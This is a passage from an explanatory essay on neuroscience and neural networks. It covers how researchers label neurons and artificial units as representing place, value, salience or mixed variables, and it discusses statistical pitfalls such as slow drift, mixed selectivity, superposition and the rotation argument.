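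Luo and colleagues then removed the units that most resembled spatial cells and found that a decoder trained on the rest could still recover position. They conclude that spatial cell types are an unavoidable by-product of complex networks and are not needed for spatial knowledge. They also conclude that neuroscientists should stop sorting cells by such intuitive labels.

The first half of that conclusion has good support. A network that never has to navigate can still produce a unit that responds in one patch of the room, so the patch alone can't justify saying that the unit is for navigation. The second half goes beyond the experiment, because removing the place-like units only took them away from the researchers' decoder. The networks themselves did not need position. A rat does have to find its way, and whether it relies on its place cells depends on what the rest of its brain does with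 them.

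## The label "value" tested on brain recordings

Experimenters can't measure value as directly as they can measure a rat's location in a study of place cells. *Representations of Value in the Brain*, a 2015 primer, defines value as a combination of everything that makes a reward desirable, such as its size, probability, the delay before it and the effort of getting it. The primer adds that economists have to infer an agent's values from its actions. They therefore say only that people choose as if they had values inside them. Leathers (2015) explains in *Representation of Value and Salience in the Primate Brain* that neuroeconomists go further and look for neurons that encode those values.

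Researchers have reported neurons that represent value in many parts of the brain, and critics have raised two main objections. The first is that some of the activity may be unrelated to the task and correlate with value only by chance. The second is that other activity may be related to the task but track a different quantity that correlates with value.

### What "value" can refer to

A rat in a maze can turn left or right for water. It expects water after 80 percent of left turns and 30 percent of right turns, and on this trial it turns left. The activity of a neuron recorded at that moment might correlate with any of at least six quantities.

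| Quantity | What it is | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Action value | The expected reward for one action, whether or not the animal takes it | 0.8 for left, 0.3 for right |
| Chosen value | The action value of the action the animal takes | 0.8 |
| State value | How good the whole situation is, which researchers approximate by the sum of the action values | 1.1 |
| Policy | The probability of taking an action, which depends on the difference between the action values | 0.78 for left |
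| Salience | How strongly a cue or event grabs attention | High for a large reward or a large penalty |
| Motivation | How hard the animal will work to get or avoid an outcome | High for a large reward or a large penalty |

Only the first three are kinds of value. But if the experimenter rewards left turns more, all six tend to rise, so a neuron whose activity correlates with any of them will look like a value neuron.

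How we explain an animal's decisions depends on which of these quantities its neurons represent. If they represent action values, the brain may estimate what each option is worth and compare the estimates, but if they represent only policy, a rat may have learned a tendency to turn left without ever estimating what a left turn is worth.

### Values from a learning model

A learning animal's expectations change from trial to trial, so researchers need a value for every trial. They often get it from Q-learning, a model in which the animal keeps one number, Q, for each action. After taking action i on trial t and receiving a reward R (1 or 0), it updates the number for that action and leaves the other alone:

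Q_i(t+1) = Q_i(t) + α(R(t) − Q_i(t))

The learning rate α determines how far each outcome moves the number. The probability of taking action 1 on the next trial depends on the difference between the two numbers:

P(action 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q₁ − Q₂)))

A larger β makes the animal pick the better action more consistently. Suppose α is 0.1, β is 2.5, and both actions start with a value of 0.5. A rewarded left turn raises the value of turning left to 0.55 and the probability of turning left again from 50 to 53 percent. If the next left turn is not rewarded, the value of turning left falls to 0.495.

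Researchers infer Q₁ and Q₂ from an animal's behavior because they can't observe them directly. They record its choices and rewards, find the α and β that make those choices most probable, and use the update rule to calculate the two values for each trial. They then regress a neuron's spike count on the two values. For each value, the regression gives a coefficient and a t-value, which is the coefficient divided by its standard error. A t-value above 2 or below −2 counts as significant at the usual 5 percent level.

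In the standard analysis, a neuron counts as an action-value neuron if it has a significant coefficient for exactly one of the two values. If both coefficients are significant, it counts as a state neuron when they have the same sign and a policy neuron when they have opposite signs. Studies using such regressions reported that 12 to 40 percent of neurons in the striatum, a deep brain structure important for learning from reward, were related to an action value. Many neuroscientists came to regard action values in the striatum as an established fact.

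### Value neurons in an anaesthetised rat

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, tested this analysis on simulated neurons, so they knew what each one represented. They simulated an animal that learned by Q-learning through four blocks of trials. In each block, one action was rewarded 50 percent of the time and the other either 10 or 90 percent of the time. Each neuron's firing rate followed one of the animal's action values, with realistic random variation in the spike counts. The standard analysis identified 42 percent of these neurons as action-value neurons and missed most of the others because of the noise.

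They then simulated neurons that had no connection to the task. Each neuron's firing rate started at 2.5 spikes per second and took a random walk, moving up or down by a small random amount on every trial. Since each of the two coefficients has a 5 percent chance of reaching significance by accident, slightly under 10 percent of these neurons should have passed, but again 42 percent did.

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein got similar results when they paired spike counts from real neurons with action values from the simulated animal, which were unrelated to the recordings.

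| Neurons | What was happening during the recording | Share that passed as action-value neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 89 in a monkey's motor cortex | The monkey was doing an unrelated task | 36% |
| 39 in the auditory cortex of rats | The rats were under anaesthesia while tones played | 23% |
| 214 in the basal ganglia of rats | The rats were learning from rewards, but different ones | 43% |

The rats were anaesthetised and made no choices, yet the share of neurons in their auditory cortex classified as "action-value neurons" was within the range previously reported for the striatum.

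### Why slow drift fools the test

Both series in the regression change slowly. An action value changes slowly because each outcome moves it only part of the way toward that outcome. A neuron's firing rate may drift because the animal is getting full, bored or tired. When two slow curves happen to move together, they keep doing so for many trials. The significance test assumes that each trial is independent evidence, so it counts a single long coincidence as dozens of separate agreements.

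A standard approximation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that successive values of one series have a correlation of r₁, successive values of the other have a correlation of r₂, and both correlations fade steadily over longer gaps. Then n trials are worth only about this many independent ones:

n(1 − r₁r₂) / (1 + r₁r₂)

The simulated sessions lasted 174 trials on average. If the correlation between successive trials is 0.9 for the action value and 0.5 for the neuron, those 174 trials carry about as much information as 66 independent ones. An unrelated neuron then has about a 22 percent chance of exceeding the threshold of 2 for a given action value, instead of 5 percent.

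Collecting more data doesn't lower the false-positive rate. In the same example, 1,000 trials provide as much evidence as about 379 independent ones. The test treats them as 1,000 independent trials, so it overstates the evidence by the same factor as before, and the false-positive rate stays at 22 percent. For a true random walk the rate rises, because the coefficient needed for significance gets smaller with more trials while the accidental coefficients don't shrink to match. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein doubled the number of blocks and got no fewer false positives.

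Econometricians have long known about this problem, and some neuroscientists had tried to deal with it. One study shuffled the spike counts within each block to estimate the coefficients expected by chance. But shuffling also destroys the drift within the block, so chance can produce larger coefficients than the shuffled data suggest. Another study added the neuron's earlier spike counts to the regression, which removes drift only as far as those counts predict it. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that both methods still labeled many unrelated neurons as representing value. They found the same problem with a method that discards neurons whose activity differs between two blocks with identical rewards. At a threshold that should have admitted 2 percent of unrelated neurons, it admitted 18 percent of random-walk neurons and 12 percent of the motor-cortex neurons.

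Their own solution was to change the threshold for the neuron's t-value. They kept the drift in the spike counts and regressed them on the action values from many other sessions. The neuron can't have been following rewards that an animal received on a different day, so these regressions show how large a t-value its drift produces by chance. The neuron passes only if the t-value for its own session is larger than nearly all of the others.

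Random-walk neurons passed this permutation test at the rate expected by chance. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein then applied the test to the recordings from the rats' basal ganglia, using the action values from the rats' own sessions. At a strict threshold of 1 percent, the standard regression classified 32 percent of the neurons as action-value neurons. The permutation test classified 3.6 percent, compared with the about 2 percent expected by chance from two tests at that threshold.

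The test also misses many action-value neurons. Even at the looser 5 percent threshold, it identified only 29 percent of the simulated ones, so a low count doesn't show that there are none. The recordings came from the nucleus accumbens, in the lower part of the striatum, and from a neighbouring structure. Researchers had reported higher shares of action-value neurons in the upper part, but the raw data were not public. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein concluded that the claim about the striatum still needed evidence, but they did not say it was false.

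### When a neuron follows the choice instead

Removing the drift leaves the objection that a neuron may follow something related to value. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein illustrated it with a simulated animal that has no action values at all. It learns a single number, W, which sets the probability of taking action 1:

P(action 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−W))

After each trial, W changes by α(2R − 1)(a − P), where a is 1 if the animal took action 1 and 0 otherwise. A reward makes the animal more likely to repeat the action it just took, and a missing reward makes it less likely to do so. This rule is enough for the animal to find the better action in every block, although it never estimates what either action is worth.

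An experimenter who saw only the choices and rewards could still fit the Q-learning model and calculate two action values. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did this, then simulated neurons whose firing followed the animal's policy. The analysis classified 38 percent of these neurons as action-value neurons. Only 14 percent had two significant coefficients with opposite signs, which would have correctly identified them as policy neurons.

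This happens because the standard analysis treats a coefficient that isn't significant as if it were zero. A policy neuron depends on both values, in opposite directions, but spike counts are noisy, so either dependence may fail to reach significance. If each has an independent one-in-three chance of reaching it, one policy neuron in nine will show both dependences, and four in nine will show exactly one and be mistaken for action-value neurons. Adding the animal's choice to the regression, a common precaution, reduced the share that passed only from 38 to 36 percent.

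A better design can separate policy from action value. If Q₁ and Q₂ have equal variance, their sum is uncorrelated with their difference. A policy neuron should follow only the difference and a state neuron only the sum, while an action-value neuron should follow both. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed an experiment in which coloured cues signal four pairs of reward probabilities in random order, so the probabilities don't drift. Once the animal has learned the cues, the researcher regresses the spike counts on the sum and the difference of the probabilities. In simulations, 32 percent of action-value neurons passed both tests, compared with 5 percent of policy neurons and 0.2 percent of random-walk neurons.

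Even this design rules out only the alternative variables it was built to exclude. A neuron's activity might track any weighted combination aQ₁ + bQ₂, and a researcher must decide, somewhat arbitrarily, which weights still count as an action value. It might also track the ratio of the values or the probability that one action is the best. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein therefore suggest that examining the distribution of t-values across a population may be more useful than classifying single neurons.

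### The signals that survive

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) answered in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values* by reanalysing recordings from their earlier studies, in which 27 rats ran through a T-shaped maze and chose the left or right arm for water. The recordings came from three parts of the striatum, four areas of the frontal cortex and the hippocampus. The team looked for action values in the spikes from the last two seconds of a delay before the rat could run to an arm.

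Shin and colleagues first measured how often various tests go wrong. They simulated neurons that had no relation to the task but had about as much correlation between neighbouring trials as their real neurons. The ordinary regression passed a little over 10 percent of these, when it should have passed 5. The error was much smaller than with the random walks, presumably because the simulated activity drifted less. But the simulation matched only the correlation from one trial to the next, and Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had argued that drift over tens of trials causes the errors. It may therefore understate the problem for some neurons.

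Four stricter tests held the error to about 5 percent. Each compares the real data with surrogate data in which any link between the neuron and the animal's behaviour is accidental:

- Session permutation, the test of Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, takes the behaviour from other sessions.
- The pseudosession test simulates new behaviour with a learning model fitted to the same animal.
- Fourier phase randomisation breaks the neuron's activity into waves of different lengths, keeps the size of each wave, and shifts it by a random amount. The artificial neuron drifts as much as the real one, but at different times.
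- A variant of this method also keeps the original distribution of spike counts.

Shin and colleagues argue that session permutation is too strict for experiments like theirs. Every session had four blocks of about 40 trials, and the better arm changed sides at each new block. In any two sessions that began with the left arm better, the value of turning left rose and fell at about the same times. A neuron that followed that value in one session would therefore also correlate with the value from the other, and the test would count this as evidence of accidental correlation. If the sessions began on opposite sides, the correlation would be negative, but the same problem would arise because the test ignores signs. The pseudosession test has the same weakness because it copies the order of the blocks.

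This is a good objection to using a low count from session permutation as evidence that action-value neurons are rare. It does not undermine positive results, since an overly strict test makes them harder to get. Even under session permutation, the share of neurons related to an action value was above chance in several areas, including the striatum, the orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus. With the other three tests, it was above chance in every area except the dorsolateral (upper outer) striatum.

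Sample size probably doesn't fully explain why the dorsolateral striatum was an exception, because the analysis included 123 neurons from that area and only 68 from the ventral striatum, where the action-value signal was significant. The claim that neurons in the striatum represent action values was therefore too broad, even as a statement about correlations. Chosen value was easier to establish, because it was related to activity in all eight areas, including the dorsolateral striatum, when the rats learned whether they had won water. This result held in every test the team used.

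### Which value is it?

Shin and colleagues then asked whether their action-value neurons might be tracking state value or policy. Depending on the area, between 26 and 63 percent of the neurons related to an action value were also related to the sum of the two values, and between 13 and 43 percent were related to the difference. Those related to an action value alone made up between 0 and 23 percent. These shares still come from sorting neurons by which coefficients reached significance, the practice that had misled earlier researchers about policy neurons.

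The team's other analysis avoids that problem by looking at the whole population, much as Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein had recommended. Each neuron can be plotted as a point, with its coefficient for the left value on one axis and its coefficient for the right value on the other. Pure action-value neurons would lie along the axes, state neurons along the diagonal where the coefficients are equal, and policy neurons along the diagonal where they are opposite. In five of the eight areas, including the ventral striatum and the orbitofrontal cortex, the points lay significantly closer to the diagonals than to the axes. Signals for the sum and difference of the two values were therefore stronger in these areas than signals for the value of either action. Overall, the coefficients seemed to vary continuously from neuron to neuron, a pattern that Shin and colleagues call random mixed selectivity.

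Recordings from monkeys showed a similar mixture of sum and difference signals. The monkeys chose between a small and a large amount of juice that came after different delays, and the values varied randomly from trial to trial, so drift can't explain the result. But the balance differed between brain areas. The sum was generally the stronger signal in the rats, while the difference was stronger in the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex.

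A little algebra shows why a better fit can't settle the matter. The left value equals half the sum of the two values plus half their difference:

Q_L = ½(Q_L + Q_R) + ½(Q_L − Q_R)

A neuron whose activity equals Q_L can therefore be described either as a pure action-value neuron or as an equal mixture of state value and approximate policy. Shin and colleagues note that regressions on the two action values fit as well as regressions on their sum and difference. Preferring one description requires a further reason, such as evidence about how later parts of the brain use the activity.

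The reanalysis gives strong evidence that activity in many areas depends statistically on something closely related to action value, and that slow drift doesn't fully explain this dependence. That largely answers the first objection for these recordings. The second objection has, if anything, gained support. The reply's data fit a looser description, in which most of these neurons carry some mixture of decision variables, better than they fit the phrase "representation of action values" in its title.

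### Large rewards and large penalties

All of these experiments used rewards, or the lack of them, as outcomes, so they can't separate value from salience (the problem with the invented unit u) or from motivation. Marvin Leathers and Carl Olson tried to separate them in monkeys in a 2012 study that is part of Leathers's dissertation.

The recordings came from the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a part of the parietal cortex that helps direct attention and eye movements. A neuron there responds to things in one part of the visual field, its response field. Earlier studies had found that the neuron fires more when an eye movement into its response field will earn a larger reward. Many neuroeconomists concluded that LIP neurons represent the value of eye movements, and that the brain decides where to look by comparing these values.

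Leathers and Olson showed two monkeys a pair of pictures, one on each side of the screen. Each picture signalled either a large or small drink of water or a long or short penalty, during which the monkey had to keep staring at one spot. After a delay, the monkey looked towards one side and got the outcome signalled by the picture there. The neurons should respond less to a picture that signals a long penalty than to one that signals a short penalty if they encode value, and more if they encode salience.

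In the first quarter of a second, the average firing rate of the 67 neurons was 21 percent higher for a large reward than for a small one, and 31 percent higher for a large penalty than for a small one. The monkeys nearly always chose the better option, so when both pictures signaled penalties, the neurons fired more for the picture that the monkey was about to reject. Leathers and Olson gave the same pictures different meanings in the two monkeys, so the stronger response to large-penalty pictures can't be explained by how the pictures looked.

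The result is less clear for individual neurons. Those that responded more to large rewards also tended to respond more to large penalties, as neurons that represent salience should, but this correlation came from one of the two monkeys.

In 2013, William Newsome and colleagues, some of whom had worked on value signals in LIP, published a comment objecting that Leathers and Olson had analysed a brief interval at the start of each trial and drawn a conclusion about the whole trial. The neurons also lacked the delay activity that other laboratories had seen, which suggested that the study had sampled the wrong population. Leathers and Olson replied that the theory they were testing places the value signals early, before the decision. Their neurons did show the early response to larger rewards on which that theory rested. They attributed the unusual delay activity to their design, in which the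 targets disappeared during the delay and did not always lie at the centre of a neuron's response field. Three neurons, a very small sample, had all the expected delay activity and also responded more to large penalties.

*Impact of appetitive and aversive outcomes on brain responses*, a 2014 review, reports the exchange, including the reply's point that the response to large penalties was undisputed. That response is enough to refute the claim that early activity in these neurons simply rises with value, but LIP neurons may still carry value later in the trial or in other tasks. *Neuronal Response to Reward and Luminance in Macaque LIP During Saccadic Choice* (2022) describes evidence that visual salience and reward both affect LIP neurons, and that different parts of LIP may have different functions. If so, a single label for the whole area may be wrong.

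The same task gave a different result in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. Leathers reports that neurons there fired more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties, as value neurons should, so the task doesn't produce a salience pattern in every brain area. But in an earlier conference abstract based on one monkey, he and Olson had described the penalty signals as weak and inconsistent, so the evidence for value in the amygdala comes mainly from rewards.

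A second experiment removed the difference in salience instead of adding penalties. On each trial the monkey could choose a safe picture with a small reward or gamble on one of two other pictures, one of which led to a large reward and the other to nothing. These two looked nearly identical, so the better one could not draw attention automatically. Early in the trial, amygdala neurons distinguished between them, but LIP neurons no longer did. The early amygdala signal suggests that at least part of the monkey's brain had already told the pictures apart, which counts against the defense that LIP represents value but the monkey needed time to distinguish them.

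Activity that seems to represent value may also reflect motivation. In 2004, Matthew Roesch and Olson compared two brain areas using rewards and penalties. Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex fired more for larger rewards and less for larger penalties. Neurons in the premotor cortex, which helps to prepare movements, fired more for both larger rewards and larger penalties, as expected if they reflected how important the movement was to the monkey. Leathers points out that even the activity of some muscles correlates with action value, and this isn't taken as evidence that muscles make economic decisions.

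### Does the brain contain values at all?

These disputes are about where the brain represents value, and most participants assume that it does so somewhere. Hayden and Niv (2021) challenge that assumption in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*. They say that much of neuroeconomics treats value as "reified in the brain", meaning that some neurons or regions have the specific purpose of encoding it. They accept that the activity of many neurons covaries with subjective value in particular tasks, but consider the possibility that the brain does not represent value. They are motivated partly by the economic concept of value, which they argue limits what researchers can learn about its neural basis.

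The simulated animal learned only a policy and computed no values, but an observer could calculate values from its choices, and neurons whose activity tracked its policy correlated with those values. If value is whatever an agent's choices reveal, an observer can assign values to any agent that chooses consistently enough. Whatever produces the choices inside the agent will probably correlate with those values, even if the agent never computed any.

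Much of the evidence on the other side concerns the orbitofrontal cortex, the area behind the eyes that Hayden and Niv name in their title. *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology* (2025) traces the value theory of this area back to early recordings of responses to taste and reward. In one set of experiments, neurons responded to an odour that had been paired with a particular juice, and the response weakened after the animal had drunk its fill of that juice. The odour had not changed, so these neurons can't have been responding only to its sensory qualities. But a full animal is also less motivated to get the juice and less likely to notice its odour.

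In later experiments, monkeys chose between juices, which let researchers calculate how much of one juice a monkey would trade for another. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* summarises the results. Some orbitofrontal neurons follow the value of one juice on offer, others the value of the chosen juice, and others which juice the monkey chose. These are roughly the inputs and outputs that a circuit for comparing values would need. Fluctuations in the neurons' activity correlate with fluctuations in choice, and electrical stimulation of the area can bias or disrupt decisions. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* (2020) claims that the encoded values affect choices, and Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022) claim more specifically, in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, that the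 area helps compare them.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation in a single task, and it makes the signals hard to dismiss as by-products. Stimulation alone doesn't identify the quantity that the neurons represent, since stimulating neurons that carry a policy would change choices too. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein made the same point about experiments in which activating neurons in the striatum changed an animal's behaviour. The case for value depends on both kinds of evidence, and especially on whether the same neurons keep tracking value as the goods and their prices change.

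The idea of a common currency, a single scale on which the brain compares all goods, is also disputed. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* (2023) reviews findings that the same regions of the human brain respond to the value of money, smells, tastes, attractive faces and beautiful scenes, and that activity in one of these regions varies with the rate at which people trade money for a look at an attractive face. The article still questions whether a common currency exists. Overlapping activity in a brain scan is weak evidence for one, because each small patch of the scan covers many neurons, and different neurons may respond to money and to faces.

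Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) make a different criticism in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values or make predictions?* They argue that the popular view neglects evidence that animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex to make choices based on value, at least when the choices are simple and the animals have experienced the values directly. They consider the alternative that the area makes predictions. The activity of a neuron that helped predict the type and amount of juice coming would covary with value in most experiments, because a drink's value depends on both.

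*Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* (2018) reports another negative result, but only for the medial part of the orbitofrontal cortex. Its introduction mentions several studies in which single orbitofrontal neurons often did not seem to encode value independently of other information.

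## Units that carry several variables at once

The invented unit u correlated with value and with the size of the outcome, but its activity depended only on salience. With salience held fixed, changing the value or the size would not have changed its activity. Other units depend on several variables, so changing any one of them while holding the rest fixed changes the unit's activity. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. Unlike u, such a unit may not have a single right label that a better experiment could find.

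### Linear and nonlinear mixing

For two variables a and b that can each be 0 or 1, this formula covers every possible average response:

r = c + w_a·a + w_b·b + w_ab·ab

A unit has pure selectivity if it depends on only one of the variables. It has linear mixed selectivity if w_a and w_b are both nonzero but w_ab is zero. If w_ab is nonzero, the selectivity is nonlinear.

For the invented apple unit, being large added 1 spike whether or not the apple was ripe, so the mixing was linear. If the unit had given 6 spikes for a large ripe apple instead of 3, being large would have added 1 spike for unripe apples and 4 for ripe ones, so w_ab would have been 3.

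*Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* defines nonlinear mixed selectivity as an interaction between variables, and gives the "Jennifer Aniston" neuron as one example. A cell that responds to the combination of "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired", but to none of these alone, is an extreme case of nonlinear mixing. A neuron that seems to respond to only one thing can therefore still have mixed selectivity.

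Whether a unit counts as mixed also depends on the list of variables. Suppose being ripe adds two grams of sugar to an apple and being large adds one. The apple unit then has mixed selectivity for ripeness and size but pure selectivity for sugar. To call it mixed, a researcher needs a reason to describe the apples by ripeness and size, for example that the animal has to judge those two properties separately.

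### What a mixed unit makes possible

Suppose an animal gets food when exactly one of two lights is on. One unit's activity is a, which is 1 when the left light is on and 0 otherwise, and another unit's activity is b, which does the same for the right light. A linear reader multiplies each activity by a weight, adds the results, and responds if the total exceeds a threshold. No choice of weights and threshold gives the right answer in every case:

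- With both lights off the total is 0. The reader should not respond, so the threshold can't be below 0.
- With one light on the reader should respond, so each weight has to be above the threshold.
- With both lights on the total is the sum of the two weights. This is also above the threshold, so the reader responds when it shouldn't.

A third unit whose activity is a times b solves the problem, since the reader can then compute a + b − 2ab. A third unit with linear mixed selectivity, such as a + 2b, would not help, because any weighted sum that includes it is still a weighted sum of a and b.

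| a | b | ab | a + b − 2ab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the exclusive-or problem. There are 16 ways to divide the four combinations of lights into "respond" and "don't respond". A linear reader of the first two units can produce 14 of them, and adding the third unit makes all 16 possible. Miller and Fusi (2013) describe the same problem with pictures. A neuron can't respond only to matching pairs of pictures if each of its input neurons encodes just one picture. It can if it also receives input from a neuron that distinguishes between the second pictures only after a particular first picture.

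The label "both lights on" fits the third unit perfectly. If each light is on half the time, independently, the unit has a correlation of 0.58 with a, 0.58 with b, and −0.58 with "exactly one light on". A researcher who considered only these three variables would have no statistical reason to choose between them. Even a researcher who found the perfect label could not tell from it that the animal needs this unit to recognise when exactly one light is on.

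### Mixed neurons in monkeys that remember two objects

Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) give a practical reason to expect mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain involved in planning and working memory. When a monkey learns a demanding task, about 40 percent of randomly sampled prefrontal cells respond to something in it. If each cell served only one task, the monkey would run out of prefrontal cells after learning two or three tasks.

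The best-known evidence that such mixing is useful comes from a 2013 analysis by Mattia Rigotti, Earl Miller, Stefano Fusi and colleagues. Two monkeys saw two different objects in sequence, chosen from a set of four, and had to remember both objects and their order. In some blocks of trials, they then judged whether a second sequence matched the first (recognition). In others, they looked at the two objects, in the order they had appeared, in an array of three (recall). Four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two tasks make 24 conditions.

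The team analysed 237 prefrontal neurons, and a large proportion had nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron responded to a certain object when it came first, but more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded mainly to two of the objects when they came second, but only in the recall task and only after one particular first object.

Rigotti and colleagues then removed the kind of selectivity experimenters usually look for. They added noise to each neuron's activity until its average was the same in both tasks, while keeping the differences between individual conditions. A linear decoder could still recover the task from the population later in the trial, when the monkey had more to remember. This is possible because a neuron may fire more in the recall task than in the other task after one object, and less after another object. These differences cancel in the neuron's average, but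 a decoder that reads many such neurons can use them.

They also counted how many ways of dividing the conditions into two groups a linear reader could produce, as in the example of the lights. With 24 conditions, there are 2²⁴ possible divisions, or about 16.8 million. The team's measure of dimensionality is the base-2 logarithm of the number the reader can produce, so its maximum is 24. Simulated neurons with pure selectivity stayed below 8. The estimate for the recorded neurons reached 24, but only after the team enlarged the population with artificial neurons, made by swapping the object labels in real responses, so it describes what a larger population of similar neurons could support.

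When the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task, the dimensionality fell, even though a decoder could still identify both objects as accurately as on correct trials. A linear readout could therefore combine the information about the objects in fewer ways. The drop in dimensionality came from the nonlinear part of the mixing. This links nonlinear mixing to behaviour only by correlation, since something else could have disturbed both the neurons and the monkeys' performance.

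Not all later recordings show as much nonlinear mixing. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* reports only limited amounts in both areas. *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* reports that some prefrontal neurons responded only to number, some only to the decision, and others combined the two.

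### Types of neuron or a continuum

Even if most neurons have mixed selectivity, they might still come in types. Suppose half of an animal's apple neurons gave 2 spikes for ripeness and 1 for size, and the other half gave 1 for ripeness and 2 for size. All of them would be mixed, but they would fall into two types, and each type could have its own label.

In *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for such types among more than 14,000 units from 43 regions of the mouse cortex, recorded by the International Brain Laboratory. They worked out how each unit's activity depended on sensory, cognitive and movement variables, then tested whether units with similar profiles formed separate groups. They found separate groups only in the primary sensory areas. Elsewhere, the profiles within a region formed what The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse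 cortex defy functional categories* describes as an undefined blob. In every region, a linear decoder could separate the population's activity patterns nearly as well as possible.

Regions still differ despite the blob. In *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, Columbia's Zuckerman Institute reports that the team could tell with surprising accuracy which area a neuron came from by its pattern of responses. The final paper came out in *Nature* in 2026.

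Defenders of specialised neurons cite a 2019 study, supported by another in 2021, of neurons in the rat's frontal cortex that are tuned to confidence and reward. Liam Paninski, who co-wrote the new analysis, answers that researchers who lower a single electrode into the brain can easily overlook the quieter cells nearby, which respond to many things. This may well have biased the older studies, but the new evidence is also limited, because it comes from mice doing one fairly simple task. Fusi told The Transmitter that neurons might respond differently in a more emotional, real-world situation.

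If the result holds, the choice of which neurons count as representing a variable is arbitrary for other variables as well as for action value. When tuning varies along a continuum, there are no natural boundaries between types of neuron, even if each neuron's tuning is clear.

### Three features in two units

Researchers call a unit in an artificial network polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, such as cats and cars. One possible reason is a shortage of units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network can store more features than it has units, which they call superposition. A feature is roughly a property of the input, such as the presence of a cat. The network stores each feature as a direction, meaning a particular weighted combination of its units.

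Two units can store three features if the directions are 120 degrees apart. Let cat, car and tree each be 1 when the thing is in the picture and 0 when it isn't:

Unit 1 = cat − 0.5·car − 0.5·tree

Unit 2 = 0.87·car − 0.87·tree

Unit 1 rises when there is a cat and falls when there is a car or a tree. Unit 2 does not respond to cats, but rises for cars and falls for trees. Their activity can be negative because they have no rectifier, the function that turns negative sums into zero. To recover a feature, the next layer weights the two units by that feature's direction. For the car feature, for example, it computes −0.5·(unit 1) + 0.87·(unit 2).

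| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat, car and tree readers | After a rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Tree | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only a cat is present, the other two readers get −0.5 instead of 0, an error called interference. A rectifier on each reader removes this error by setting negative values to zero, so the network recovers any single feature exactly. When two features are present, their readers' outputs are too small, and when all three are present, every output is zero, as it would be for an empty picture.

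Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is rarely present. If each of the three features appears in 5 percent of pictures, independently of the others, then 95 percent of the pictures that contain any of them contain only one. If each appears in half of the pictures, that share drops to 43 percent.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions, and the solutions changed with sparsity as this reasoning suggests. When the features were usually present, the network gave each of the two most important ones its own dimension and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 percent of the time, the network stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it stored all five in directions that formed a pentagon. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how much of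 this applies to real networks.

Polysemantic units have other possible causes. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a mathematical result showing that random starting weights can leave some units responding to several features even when there are more units than features. A polysemantic unit is therefore not enough to show that the network had too few units for its features.

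Mixed selectivity and superposition can make a single unit equally hard to interpret, but they solve different problems. In the example of the lights, a third unit let a linear reader use more combinations of two variables. In the picture example, the units are just sums, and the mixing saves space. So the tuning of a unit that responds to two things doesn't by itself show whether the system needs their combination or only lacks room to keep them apart.

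### The rotation argument

Even when there are enough units, there is a reason to doubt that any one of them has its own meaning. Suppose two units in a linear network carry the values of turning left and turning right, Q_L and Q_R. Someone could replace them with units that carry the following, and adjust the next layer to match:

Unit 1 = (Q_L + Q_R)/√2

Unit 2 = (Q_L − Q_R)/√2

For the maze rat's values of 0.8 and 0.3, the new units would give 0.78 and 0.35. The next layer can still recover both values from the sum and the difference, so the network's output is the same for every input. But a researcher recording from the original network would report two action-value units, while one recording from the altered network would report a state-value unit and a policy unit.

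*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) states the argument in general form. Let W₁ be the weights into a layer, W₂ the weights out of it, and O any rotation of its axes. Then:

W₂W₁x = (W₂O⁻¹)(OW₁)x

The bracketed weights belong to a different network, with different units, that computes the same function. If nothing distinguishes one set of axes from another, it is arbitrary which variables end up on single units, and the labels are arbitrary too.

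The usual objection is that real units are not linear. Suppose the inputs to two units sum to 1 and −1. A rectifier changes these sums to 1 and 0. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first, as in the value example, makes the sums 0 and 1.41, which the rectifier leaves unchanged. Rotating the axes back then gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the network no longer computes the same thing. A neuron has a similar nonlinearity, because it doesn't fire below a threshold and its firing rate can't be negative.

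Researchers say a layer like this has a privileged basis, meaning that its unit axes differ from other directions. Elhage and colleagues consider this the minimum condition for asking what a single unit means. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee it, and superposition makes it less likely.

### Do real units stand out?

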